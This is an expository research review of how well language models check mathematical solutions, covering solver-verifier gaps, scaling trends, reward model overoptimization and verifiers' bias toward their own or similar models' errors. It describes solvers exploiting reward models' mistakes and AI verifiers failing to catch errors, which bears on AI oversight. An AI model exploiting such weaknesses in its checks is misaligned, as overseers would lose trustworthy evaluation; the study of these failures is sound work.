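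| Qwen2 model | Puzzles solved before filtering | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.7% | −0.1 points |
| 1.5 billion | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72 billion | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

On sudoku, filtering almost tripled the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy, whereas a curve fitted to the three smaller models would have shown no gain at that size. Song and colleagues suggest that most models' pretraining data included examples of checking mathematical solutions but not sudoku solutions, so on sudoku the models have to rely on general reasoning, which the smaller ones lack.

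Large size alone did not guarantee a gain on sudoku. Llama-3.1-70B gained 5.5 points and Qwen1.5-72B gained 1.2, but Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B both lost almost a point. Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B were released a few months apart, yet their changes in score differ by more than six points.

On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point at every model size, even though the Qwen2 models' accuracy on 3,610 questions rose from 6.5% at 0.5 billion parameters to 41.5% at 72 billion. Checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it, so a model that gets a fact wrong has little basis for checking its answer.

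The conjecture also holds up poorly outside base models. The post-trained versions of Qwen1.5 showed no scaling on GSM8K, and those of Qwen2.5 showed none on MATH. The post-trained Llama 2 models did show scaling, but there were only three of them. Lu and colleagues list the restriction to base models as a limitation of the study, and they later found that strong reasoning models gain little from checking their own work.

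Self-checking also has diminishing returns when a model trains on the solutions it accepts. Song and colleagues repeated this training with Qwen1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) describes such a process with equations in which the solver and verifier both improve more slowly as the gap between them narrows, and the gap may never close completely. The equations relate the gap to training time, so they cannot predict it for a larger model.

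### Separate solvers and verifiers

Song and colleagues also had Llama 2 and Qwen2 models check solutions from models of other sizes in the same family, so that they could vary the solver and the verifier separately. When they kept the solver fixed, the gap grew with the verifier's pretraining compute. This is their best evidence that larger models judge better, because the verifiers all checked the same solutions.

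When Song and colleagues kept the verifier fixed, the gap shrank as the solver's compute grew. They attribute this to stronger solvers making errors that are harder to detect. The shrinking gap alone can't establish that, since a verifier with constant error rates also adds fewer points to a more accurate solver's score. *Hard2Verify* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It compared how often verifiers caught different solvers' mistakes and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's were the hardest to catch.

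A formula for the whole grid would need one term for the verifier's compute and another for the solver's. Song and colleagues did not propose one, but they suggested looking for the solver and verifier that together give the highest accuracy for a fixed amount of compute. They warned that this could take a very large number of experiments.

### Gao and colleagues' formula for reward models

Researchers have come closer to a scaling law for reward models, which judge responses to all kinds of requests, usually without an answer key. Developers train a reward model on pairs of responses to give a higher score to the one people prefer. A solver selected or trained for high scores can start to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The true quality of its responses rises at first but later falls, while the scores keep rising.

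Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to define true quality. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, each on the same 90,000 comparisons labeled by the large one. A solver with 1.2 billion parameters generated n responses to each request, and the small reward model selected the one it scored highest.

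The formula for true quality under this selection is

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected responses have moved from the solver's usual output. Its square is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 2.4 for 1,000 responses and 3.2 for 60,000. α is the initial gain per unit of d, and β controls how quickly the reward model's mistakes reduce that gain. For a solver trained by reinforcement learning, the formula becomes R = d(α − β log d).

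Quality under selection peaks at d = α/2β, where R = α²/4β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, R peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 responses. If a better reward model lowers β by a fifth, to 0.16, the peak rises to 1.56 and quality doesn't start to fall until about 47,000 responses.

Gao and colleagues found that both constants changed smoothly with the reward model's size, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, α could be the same at every size, so only β had to vary with size. Larger reward models had a smaller β.

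This work meets most of the conditions for a scaling law. The reward models share one architecture and one set of training data, their sizes span a factor of 1,000, and there is an explicit formula. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for selection after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it successfully forecast results for up to 60,000. That forecast was for more selection, not for a larger reward model. Two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters judged barely better than chance and did not follow the trend, so Gao and colleagues left them out.

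The formula may be relevant to mathematics, since accuracy with Cobbe and colleagues' verifier also rose and then fell as the number of candidate solutions grew. But it would need changes to apply to accuracy, because it allows R to fall without limit as d grows, and accuracy can't fall below zero.

Later work extended the formula to other training methods and to the amount of data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the version for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) argue that the highest quality that selection can reach grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. They reason that the problem resembles picking the largest of many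 random draws from a bell curve, where each extra draw helps less than the one before.

Their experiments show how hard it is to identify the right formula even with good data. They trained ten reward models with 0.6 billion parameters on different amounts of data, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The fit with √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and the fit with log M explained 99.0%, a difference well within chance. With noisier labels, log M fitted slightly better. The tests on noiseless labels favoured √(log M) only for reward models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Since ten points over a 500-fold range can't always separate the two formulas, the three or four sizes in most families of mathematical verifiers won't reliably do so either. Aouad and colleagues give no formula for the effect of the reward model's size.

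### Different trends for different kinds of test

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models on a far larger scale. They collected about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and treated the answer with more net votes as the better one. Their reward models started from Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. They then measured loss on test sets of three kinds:

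- Adversarial tests pair a sound response with one that has a planted error or that reads well but misses the point. Loss fell as a power law with more training data, at every size.
- Objective tests pair a right answer with a wrong one, in subjects that include mathematics and programming. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any of the six, and the 7-billion-parameter model improved weakly on two and got worse on others. Only the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six.
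- Subjective tests record which response people or GPT-4 preferred. More training data did not reduce loss at any size.

The power laws here describe the effect of training data at a fixed model size. Three sizes are too few to test a formula for parameters, and the objective results would be hard to fit with one. Results from a model that learns nothing about mathematics from 15 million examples can't be used to estimate the slope for a model that does learn. The flat subjective results may be due more to the tests than to the models, because some of the human and GPT-4 preferences favour length or formatting. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of these tests.

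They also fine-tuned reward models on three smaller sets of preferences, starting from either the original Qwen2.5 models or those already trained on StackExchange votes. Two of their benchmarks, PPE and RM-Bench, include pairs of right and wrong solutions to MATH problems. The table shows how many points of accuracy the reward model gained from 7 to 72 billion parameters.

| Fine-tuning data | PPE, no votes | PPE, after votes | RM-Bench, no votes | RM-Bench, after votes |
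|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | −1.1 | +5.5 | +2.1 | +1.7 |
| UltraFeedback (100,000 pairs) | +1.0 | +3.8 | +1.6 | +2.1 |
| RLHFlow (800,000 pairs) | +0.4 | +2.9 | +11.3 | +5.8 |

On PPE, a tenfold increase in size helps only after training on the votes. On RM-Bench, training on the votes barely changes the benefit of size with two of the fine-tuning sets and halves it with the third. Although both benchmarks use the same kind of question about problems from the same source, the benefit of size ranges from slightly negative to more than 11 points. A formula with parameter count as its only variable could not describe these results.

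*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) gives a formula that depends only on the number of parameters, N. Its reward models follow L = 0.9 × N^−0.0425, where L is loss on held-out data, so a tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by about 9%. The fit explains 98.9% of the variation. The loss is measured on the models' own training task, and the formula does not convert it into the share of flawed solutions that a reward model would accept.

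### No fitted law for mathematical verification by late 2026

As of December 2026, no published formula appears to predict a mathematical verifier's error rate from its size, compute or base model. The straight line in *Mind the Gap* comes closest, but later papers have cited it for more than it shows. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which trains models to write better by having them compare their own drafts, cites *Mind the Gap* as showing that the gap "scales with model size", but only the relative gap grew, and only with some ways of prompting. Its training method did work better at larger sizes, with the win rate over the untrained model rising from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion, but this win rate doesn't separate better judging from better writing.

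*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to train models that write stories, then had a 32-billion-parameter judge rate the stories. A formula using the logarithms of the training judge's size and the writer's size explained 95% of the variation in ratings across 16 combinations. Each doubling of the training judge's size was associated with an increase of 136 Elo points (a rating based on pairwise wins) for judges that answered immediately and 116 for judges that reasoned first.

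Raychev and colleagues caution that these fits are not predictions for new sizes, and they did not systematically test mathematics. They also found that judges that reasoned first agreed more often with the 32-billion-parameter judge on a fixed set of stories, but training with judges that answered immediately produced the better writer in seven of eight matched comparisons. A formula that predicts a verifier's accuracy would therefore not necessarily predict how well a solver trained with it performs.

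Other papers use "scaling" to mean something other than model size, or report a trend without fitting a formula. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports "verification scaling", but those experiments used a single verifier model and varied how finely it scored each attempt at a coding task, how many times it did so, and on how many criteria. *PRIME* (2026) tested verifiers on mathematics and engineering and found that the accuracy of open models rises steadily with parameter count, from 75.2% for Qwen3-4B to 81.6% for GPT-OSS-120B. However, these two models come from different developers, and GPT-OSS-120B has only about 5 billion active parameters, nearly the same as Qwen3-4B.

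Researchers have already tested whether formulas fitted to smaller models predict how well larger ones solve problems, a test still missing for judgment. *Pixel is All You Need* (2026) fitted power laws to the error per reasoning step of models with 7.6 to 130 million parameters that reason in images. The measured errors of a model with 458 million parameters came within 2% of the prediction on one group of tasks and 8% on another. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted benchmark accuracy for models with up to 6.7 times the training compute of any in the fit, and was off by less than 3 points on average. An error of nearly 3 points would still be too large for predictions about self-checking to be of much use, because filtering by written scores with a pass mark of 8 added at most 3.6 points to any of the 21 models in *Mind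 the Gap*.

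## Thirty-seven models checking their own solutions and those of other families

When a model checks its own work, making it larger changes both the solver and the verifier. To separate the two roles, Lu and colleagues had 21 post-trained models check one another's solutions as well as their own, giving 441 solver-verifier pairs. They also tested 16 base models, mainly to study post-training.

| Series | Post-trained sizes (billions of parameters) | Base versions tested |
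|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1, 3, 8, 70 | all four sizes |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32, 72 | all seven sizes |
| Qwen3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 | all but the largest |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 1.5, 7, 14, 32 | none |

The distilled DeepSeek models are small open models that learned to reason at length from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Lu and colleagues count base and post-trained versions as separate families, which makes seven in all.

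Two of the nine benchmarks, GSM8K (1,319 problems) and AIME (963), consist of mathematical word problems. The other seven are sudoku, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, common-sense questions and three sets of questions on academic subjects. Most published results are averages over all nine, so the trends with model size describe verification in general more than verification of mathematics.

In the prompt, the verifier is a teacher who must decide whether a student's answer is accurate and the reasoning sound. The labels depend only on the final answer, so rejecting a right answer because of a wrong step counts as a false rejection. This could matter on AIME, since solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step are common on hard problems.

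### How much a verifier can add

Verifier gain follows from three rates. Let a be the share of the solver's solutions that are right, T the share of right solutions that the verifier accepts, and F its false acceptance rate. Of all solutions, the verifier then accepts a share aT that are right and a share (1 − a)F that are wrong. The accuracy of the accepted solutions, called precision, is

precision = aT / (aT + (1 − a)F)

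and verifier gain is precision minus a. The difference simplifies to

gain = a(1 − a)(T − F) / (aT + (1 − a)F)

A verifier therefore helps only if it is more likely to accept a correct solution than an incorrect one. The gain shrinks towards zero as the solver's accuracy approaches 0% or 100%.

If a solver is right half the time and a verifier accepts 90% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones, precision is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.20), or 69%, which is 19 points above the solver's accuracy. If the solver is right 90% of the time and the verifier accepts 95% of right solutions and 60% of wrong ones, precision is 0.855 / (0.855 + 0.06), or 93%, a gain of only 3 points. Yet in both cases, the error rate among accepted solutions is more than a third lower than the solver's.

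Gain can fall while a verifier becomes more accurate. If a larger verifier in the first example accepted 98% of right solutions and 45% of wrong ones, its accuracy would rise from 75% to 76.5%, but the gain would drop from 19.2 to 18.5 points.

To test whether the formula predicts real improvements, Lu and colleagues took twelve models, the three smallest from each post-trained family, and tried all 144 solver-verifier pairs. The solver wrote up to ten solutions, stopping when the verifier accepted one. The predicted and actual gains correlated more strongly with ten attempts than with three.

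A strong correlation shows that the formula ranks pairs well, but the formula can still overestimate the gain. Suppose the solver in the first example is right 90% of the time on the easy half of the problems and 10% of the time on the hard half. If it retries each problem until the verifier accepts a solution, it gets 95% of the easy problems and 20% of the hard ones right. The average is about 58%, a gain of 8 points instead of the 19 the formula predicts. The formula pools all accepted solutions, most of which come from easy problems, whereas retrying eventually produces one accepted solution per problem, so easy and hard problems count equally.

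### Fewer false rejections, erratic false acceptance

Larger verifiers were more accurate and rejected fewer correct solutions. Their false acceptance rates were erratic and often rose with size, for example when DeepSeek models checked other DeepSeek models. Similarly, most of the benefit of size for prompted Qwen2.5 models on ProcessBench came from rejecting fewer correct solutions.

Lu and colleagues report these trends for three settings, in which a model checks its own solutions, those of other models in its family, or those of models in other families.

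| Solutions checked | False acceptance as the verifier's own problem-solving improves | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | rises | smallest, with no improvement in better solvers |
| Its family's | rises | slightly larger in better solvers |
| Other families' | falls slightly | largest |

The comparison across families is the fairest test of size, because all verifiers in a family check the same outside solvers. Within a family, each verifier checks every member except itself, so the largest one checks only smaller models' solutions. Its task should be easier, which makes a rise in false acceptance within a family more striking.

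Lu and colleagues plot the error rates against model size but don't list the values or fit a formula, although Qwen2.5 comes in seven sizes. A formula for verifier accuracy alone would miss the false acceptance rate, which is less predictable. Gupta and Joshi's (2026) survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers*, also reports that larger verifiers are not reliably harder to mislead.

### The two mathematical benchmarks

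Verification worked best on GSM8K, AIME, sudoku and the logic puzzles. Verifier accuracy was high relative to solver accuracy on these four benchmarks, and the gains were larger in all three settings. Verification added less on questions about science, society or common sense, much as Song and colleagues had found for trivia.

Matrix multiplication belonged to the less favourable group even though it is pure calculation. Lu and colleagues explain that there is no shortcut for checking a matrix product. Multiplying both sides by a random vector and comparing the results is in fact a shortcut, but for their 4-by-4 matrices it saves only a quarter of the multiplications.

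Across the benchmarks, gains within and between families tended to be larger where solvers were more accurate. AIME was an exception, and Lu and colleagues suggest that some models had seen similar problems during post-training. Their AIME set goes back to 1983, so many of the problems have been public for decades. A verifier that has memorized an answer can reject a wrong solution without checking its steps.

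These benchmark results suggest that mathematics is well suited to verification. Because they are averages over verifiers of all sizes, they don't show whether false acceptance on GSM8K or AIME rises with verifier size.

### Solutions that resemble the verifier's own

Lu and colleagues suspected that verifiers are biased towards solutions like the ones they would write themselves. They used a small text model to turn each solution into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measured how similar two models were by comparing the embeddings of their solutions to the same problems. Verifiers accepted wrong solutions more often when the solver was more similar to them, both in the 24 pairs within families and in the 108 pairs across families. Gains fell as similarity rose in the pairs across families, but gains within families were too small to show a clear trend.

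They repeated the analysis with a different measure of similarity, the probability that the verifier assigns to the solver's text, adjusted for how predictable that solver's text is to verifiers in general. False acceptance again rose with similarity, with a slope of 0.238 within families and 0.459 across them. As similarity increased, gain fell across families (slope −0.183) but rose very slightly within them (0.043).

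The similarity results come from the same twelve models as the retry experiment, all with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so they can't show whether the bias is stronger or weaker in larger verifiers.

Embeddings also reflect wording, length and layout, so two models that both reason at length may look similar even if they make different mistakes. Similar models may also be about equally strong. The gain depends on the solver's accuracy too, so a strong verifier could improve weak, dissimilar solvers more than similar ones even if it isn't biased towards its own style.

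A verifier could accept more wrong answers from models that make the same mistakes it does, even if it has no preference for familiar text. Suppose it judges by solving the problem itself and comparing answers. If it repeats the solver's mistake 60% of the time, it will accept 60% of that solver's wrong answers. The rate falls to 20% for another family whose mistakes it repeats only 20% of the time.

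A measure based on shared mistakes comes closer to this mechanism. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared models by how often they chose the same option on multiple-choice questions, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. In its general form, the measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

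Nine verifiers then judged, without an answer key, 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions from 14 subjects. All nine accepted more answers from models whose mistakes resembled their own. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had got 51% of the multiple-choice versions right and Qwen2.5-7B 41%.

More accurate solvers deserve higher marks, so Goel and colleagues also calculated the correlation between similarity and marks after adjusting for the solver's accuracy.

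| Verifier series | 7–9 billion | 27–32 billion | 70–72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.65 | – | 0.45 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.65 | 0.65 | – |

The correlation was weaker in the larger Qwen and Llama verifiers, which suggests that size reduces this bias without removing it. But the marks combine accepted right answers with accepted wrong ones, so the correlations don't measure false acceptance directly.

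Choosing a verifier from another family may also help less as models improve. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine frontier verifiers overlapped so much that their nine votes were equivalent to about two independent ones.

### A model's own wrong answers to MATH problems

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested eleven verifiers with 3 to 72 billion parameters on MATH-500 problems. They showed each verifier two solutions, its own and one by another model, and asked which was better. They used the same seven other models for every verifier and repeated each comparison with the order of the solutions reversed.

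Models that were better at solving problems were also better at picking the right solution when only one of the two was right, with a correlation of 0.80 across the eleven models. But when their own solution was the wrong one, strong models tended to choose it more often than weak models did. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own solution in 86% of these cases, although it did so in only 55% of all comparisons.

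This tendency could be favouritism, or it could arise because the problems a model gets wrong are also the ones it is least able to judge. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for favouritism by replacing the verifier's wrong solution with another model's wrong solution to the same problem. If the verifier chooses the substitute just as often, it doesn't matter who wrote the solution.

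The table shows the average probability that a verifier chose its own wrong solution over a right one, and how much higher this was than the probability for the substitutes.

| Verifier | Wrong solutions | Chose its own | Excess over substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 71 | 48.1% | −1.5 points |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 29 | 49.7% | 9.4 points |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 28 | 35.7% | −2.8 points |
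| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 24 | 49.1% | 12.4 points |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 20 | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 144 | 30.6% | −5.1 points |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 129 | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 73 | 28.3% | −2.1 points |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 50 | 21.4% | −3.8 points |

Most of the apparent favouritism disappears. Llama models of every size chose their own wrong solutions no more often than other models' wrong solutions. Some favouritism remains in Qwen2.5 and is greatest in the largest model, but the trend is uneven and rests on few problems. The excess at 72 billion parameters is unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for the eleven models tested, but the excess at 32 billion could be.

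Lu and colleagues did not include this control, so when a model accepts many of its own errors, they can't tell how much is due to its having written them and how much to its inability to judge those problems. Their 441 pairs could support a statistical adjustment like the one in *Verification Mirage* (2026), which tested models on questions about medical images. That paper estimated the odds that a verifier accepts a wrong answer, adjusting for how lenient the verifier is, which model wrote the answer and which dataset it came from. After this adjustment, verifiers still accepted their own errors more often than other models' errors.

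### Post-training in two Qwen series

Lu and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Post-training raised problem-solving accuracy by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. The post-trained models rejected fewer of their own correct solutions but accepted more of their own wrong ones. In both series, they gained less than the base models from checking their own solutions but substantially more from checking those of other families, especially in Qwen3.

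The improvement in checking other families' solutions is better evidence about judgment than the self-checking results, because the base and post-trained versions check solutions from mostly the same solvers. In self-checking, post-training changes the solver as well as the checker.

The cause is less clear. Lu and colleagues attribute the effects mainly to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards a model for solutions that are better than its other attempts at the same problem. But according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the five models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters learned from the outputs of larger Qwen3 models instead. These five sizes are also the only ones with a base version in the comparison. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 verifier therefore differs from the smaller ones in post-training as well as size. *Beyond Solving*, the version of the study listed by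 the ICLR conference, refers only to "post-training" where the earlier version has "reasoning post-training".

Reasoning models aren't consistently better or worse than ordinary models at judging their own work. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that distilled DeepSeek models were the least likely to choose a wrong solution of their own over a right one. But *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters favoured their own answers, and not necessarily less than ordinary models did.

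The base models behind these families are also related. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the distilled DeepSeek models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters start from Qwen2.5-Math, and the one with 32 billion from the general Qwen2.5 model. Qwen2.5 models generated part of Qwen3's pretraining text, some of it mathematical. Of the four series, only Llama 3 has no such link to Qwen2.5.

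Many of the pairs that Lu and colleagues count as cross-family therefore share some pretraining. If shared pretraining makes models miss the same errors, verifiers that share no pretraining with the solver might do even better than the cross-family averages. Comparing DeepSeek verifiers on Qwen2.5 and Llama solutions would help show how much the base model matters. The change of base model also makes it harder to interpret the size trend within the DeepSeek family, which Lu and colleagues use as their example of false acceptance rising with size.

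### Models that already check while solving

Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gain little from checking their own work because they already check it while solving. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong", and found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

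An invented example shows how this could raise false acceptance without making judgment worse. A model's first drafts are right on 60 of 100 problems, and its check catches and corrects half of the 40 errors, so 80 of the finished solutions are right. The other 20 contain the errors that the check missed, so a second check of the same kind accepts them all. The check's false acceptance rate would therefore be 50% on the first drafts but 100% on the finished solutions, and its gain would fall from 15 points to zero.

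The same reasoning explains why these models can still be useful for checking other families' solutions, whose errors haven't already been through the same check. It doesn't explain the results for Qwen2.5. Post-training made those models accept their own errors more often and gain less from self-checking, even though the post-trained models almost never use the phrases on the list.

The phrases are also only a rough sign of checking. A model may write "wait" and then change nothing, and a longer solution has more chances to contain one of the phrases. Lu and colleagues also discarded outputs without a final answer in the required format, including any that were still unfinished at the limit of 8,192 tokens. This probably removed some of the hardest AIME problems for the models that reason longest.

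Lu and colleagues found small gains from self-checking in strong reasoning models, whereas Song and colleagues found that self-checking improves with pretraining compute. Differences in measures and models explain much of this apparent conflict. Song and colleagues' trend was in the relative gap of base models, while Lu and colleagues report the plain gain of post-trained models. Lu and colleagues also found larger gains in the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 series than in Qwen3 and DeepSeek.

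Qwen3 could be used to test this explanation directly, because the same model can solve problems with or without long reasoning. If a second check adds little because the model already checks its work while solving, that check should help more when the model solves without long reasoning. The test would need to use the same verifier in both cases and account for the difference in solver accuracy. Lu and colleagues do not report such a test.

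## Where a larger verifier stops helping

How much a larger verifier helps depends on the problem and the solver. Averages over hundreds of solver-verifier pairs hide this. *Variation in Verification*, by Zhou, Xu and colleagues, examined both factors using 15 post-trained models as solvers and as verifiers. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral series, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A stronger verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty with weak or middling solvers. It added little on the hardest problems or when the solver was strong.

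### Measuring difficulty and balancing the samples

The mathematical part of the experiment uses 2,347 problems from eight benchmarks, ranging from GSM8K to AIME. Each of the 15 models attempted every problem 64 times, which gave about 2.25 million solutions. A problem's difficulty score, d, is the share of correct attempts averaged over the models, so a high score means an easy problem.

For each problem, the verifiers judged eight of each solver's 64 solutions, four right and four wrong where the solver had produced enough of both. Without this balancing, the sample would have included few wrong solutions to easy problems and few right solutions to hard ones. The verifiers had no answer key and explained their reasoning before giving a verdict.

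A strong solver's errors come mostly from hard problems, so comparing solvers takes more care. To compare how easy the errors were to catch, Zhou and colleagues kept only problems on which every solver had made at least one error. For each problem, they drew one wrong solution per solver, and they averaged the results over eight such draws. This ensures that the solvers' errors come from the same problems, but it leaves out problems that the best solvers always got right. They compared correct solutions in the same way.

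### False rejections on hard problems

Verifiers in every model family rejected more correct solutions as the problems got harder. Gupta and Joshi cite a false rejection rate of 49.0% on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. Difficulty had no consistent effect on false acceptance.

One cause is that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one of the hardest problems, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The bags end up with the same contents if Bob returns either of the two balls that match in colour, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B solved this correctly, but GPT-4o rejected its solution because it wrongly required Bob to return the same ball Alice had moved. GPT-4o gave the probability as 1/5, although the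 answer on that reading would be 1/6.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that such rejections become more common as problems get harder, because the verifier's own answer is then more likely to be wrong.

Some of the other false rejections may have been justified. The prompt asked verifiers to identify any mistakes, but, as in Lu and colleagues' study, rejecting a solution for a wrong step counted as an error if its answer was right. Solutions like this are more common on hard problems, which would exaggerate the effect of difficulty. Measuring the exaggeration would require human labels for each step.

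Multiple-choice logic questions give separate evidence that verifiers compare a solution's answer with their own. Suppose a verifier always picks a wrong option on three-option questions and accepts only solutions that match its choice. It will reject every right solution. If the solver's wrong answers are spread evenly over the two wrong options, it will also accept half of the wrong solutions. Its balanced accuracy is then 25%, compared with 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy did fall below 50% on the hardest logic questions, but not in mathematics, where two wrong answers are less likely to match.

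### Errors by stronger solvers

Nearly all the verifiers accepted a larger share of wrong solutions to mathematical problems when the solver was stronger. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those by Qwen3-32B.

Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that weak solvers contradict themselves, while strong solvers make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it. In their example, two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick an odd prime, so the answer is 1/36 + 25/36 = 13/18.

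On a probability problem, Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, but then added the case where the sum is odd and concluded that the probability was 1. The verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, caught the contradiction and worked out the right answer. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2 and gave 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this solution, even though it had already solved the problem correctly. A larger verifier that is better at solving problems won't catch such errors if it follows the solution's reasoning instead of working independently.

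The drop from 68% to 17% probably has other causes too. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 are related, and Lu and colleagues found that verifiers accept more wrong solutions from models similar to themselves. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute, since a strong solver is more likely to give a right answer that the key marks as wrong. But these mistakes can't explain most of the drop. If the verifier rejected 68% of truly wrong solutions and 5% of right ones, about four fifths of Qwen3-32B's "wrong" solutions would have to be right to bring the rejection rate down to 17%.

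### Harder errors or a more lenient verifier

A verifier can accept more wrong solutions from a strong solver because it gives that solver higher scores overall, even if it is no worse at telling right from wrong. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, tested this with 19 reward models, which scored solutions that Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters wrote for MATH-500 problems. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 passed the larger solver's wrong answers more often than the smaller one's. When Iyengar set a separate pass mark for each solver, so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 passed the larger solver's wrong answers more often, about as many as chance would produce.

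The same thing could have happened with the prompted verifiers, which also accepted nearly all the right solutions from the strongest solvers. Suppose Qwen2.5-72B accepts 85% of Llama-3.1-8B's right solutions, and that it gives each solution an internal score and accepts those above a pass mark. If the scores of right and wrong solutions follow bell curves of equal width, lowering the pass mark enough to raise acceptance of wrong solutions from 32% to 83% would also raise acceptance of right ones from 85% to 99%. Balanced accuracy would fall from about 77% to 58%, but AUC would not change.

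This matters for scaling because a loss of balanced accuracy that comes partly from poor calibration can be mistaken for a limit on what verifiers can detect. Adjusting the pass mark for each solver would recover some of the loss. A verifier that only answers "correct" or "incorrect" has no pass mark to adjust, but a developer could create one by asking for a graded score.

The evidence that stronger solvers' errors are harder to catch is clearer for computer programs. Iyengar compared the original tests for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with a much larger set of tests used to determine which programs were correct. The original tests passed 1.5% of the faulty programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Across 17 solvers, this false acceptance rate rose almost in step with accuracy. Every solver faced the same original tests, so the stronger solvers'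 errors must have been harder for those tests to detect.

### Solving ability and checking ability

Across all the mathematical problems, verifiers that were better at solving problems were also better at checking solutions, and the relation was nearly linear. When Zhou and colleagues grouped the problems by difficulty, this relation held only for problems of medium difficulty.

| Problems | Difficulty score | Balanced accuracy as the verifier's solving ability rises |
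|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.1 to 0.3 | rises until the verifier solves 10% to 20% of them, then levels off near 65% |
| Medium | 0.4 to 0.5 | rises almost in a straight line, with a correlation above 0.9 |
| Easy | 0.8 to 0.9 | rises in a straight line, then much faster once the verifier solves about 90% |

On problems with a score between 0.2 and 0.3, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but as verifiers both had a balanced accuracy of about 70%. On medium problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 80% and had a balanced accuracy of 75%, while a model that solved about 50% had a balanced accuracy of 70%. Even where balanced accuracy rises linearly with solving ability, a model that solves many more problems is only modestly better at checking solutions. Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-7B both solved nearly all of the easiest problems, but their balanced accuracy differed by about 10 points.

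The levelling off on hard problems has no complete explanation. Zhou and colleagues suggest that even the best verifiers aren't good enough at solving these problems for further gains to matter. But a verifier that only solved the problem and compared answers would still benefit. Let s be the share of problems it solves, and c the chance that it makes the same mistake as the solver when both are wrong. It accepts a share s of right solutions and rejects 1 − c(1 − s) of wrong ones, so

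balanced accuracy = [s + 1 − c(1 − s)] / 2

Raising s from 40% to 60% should add at least 10 points, whatever c is, but there is no visible gain between the two Qwen models. This suggests that they rely partly on something other than their own answers, such as how convincing the solution looks.

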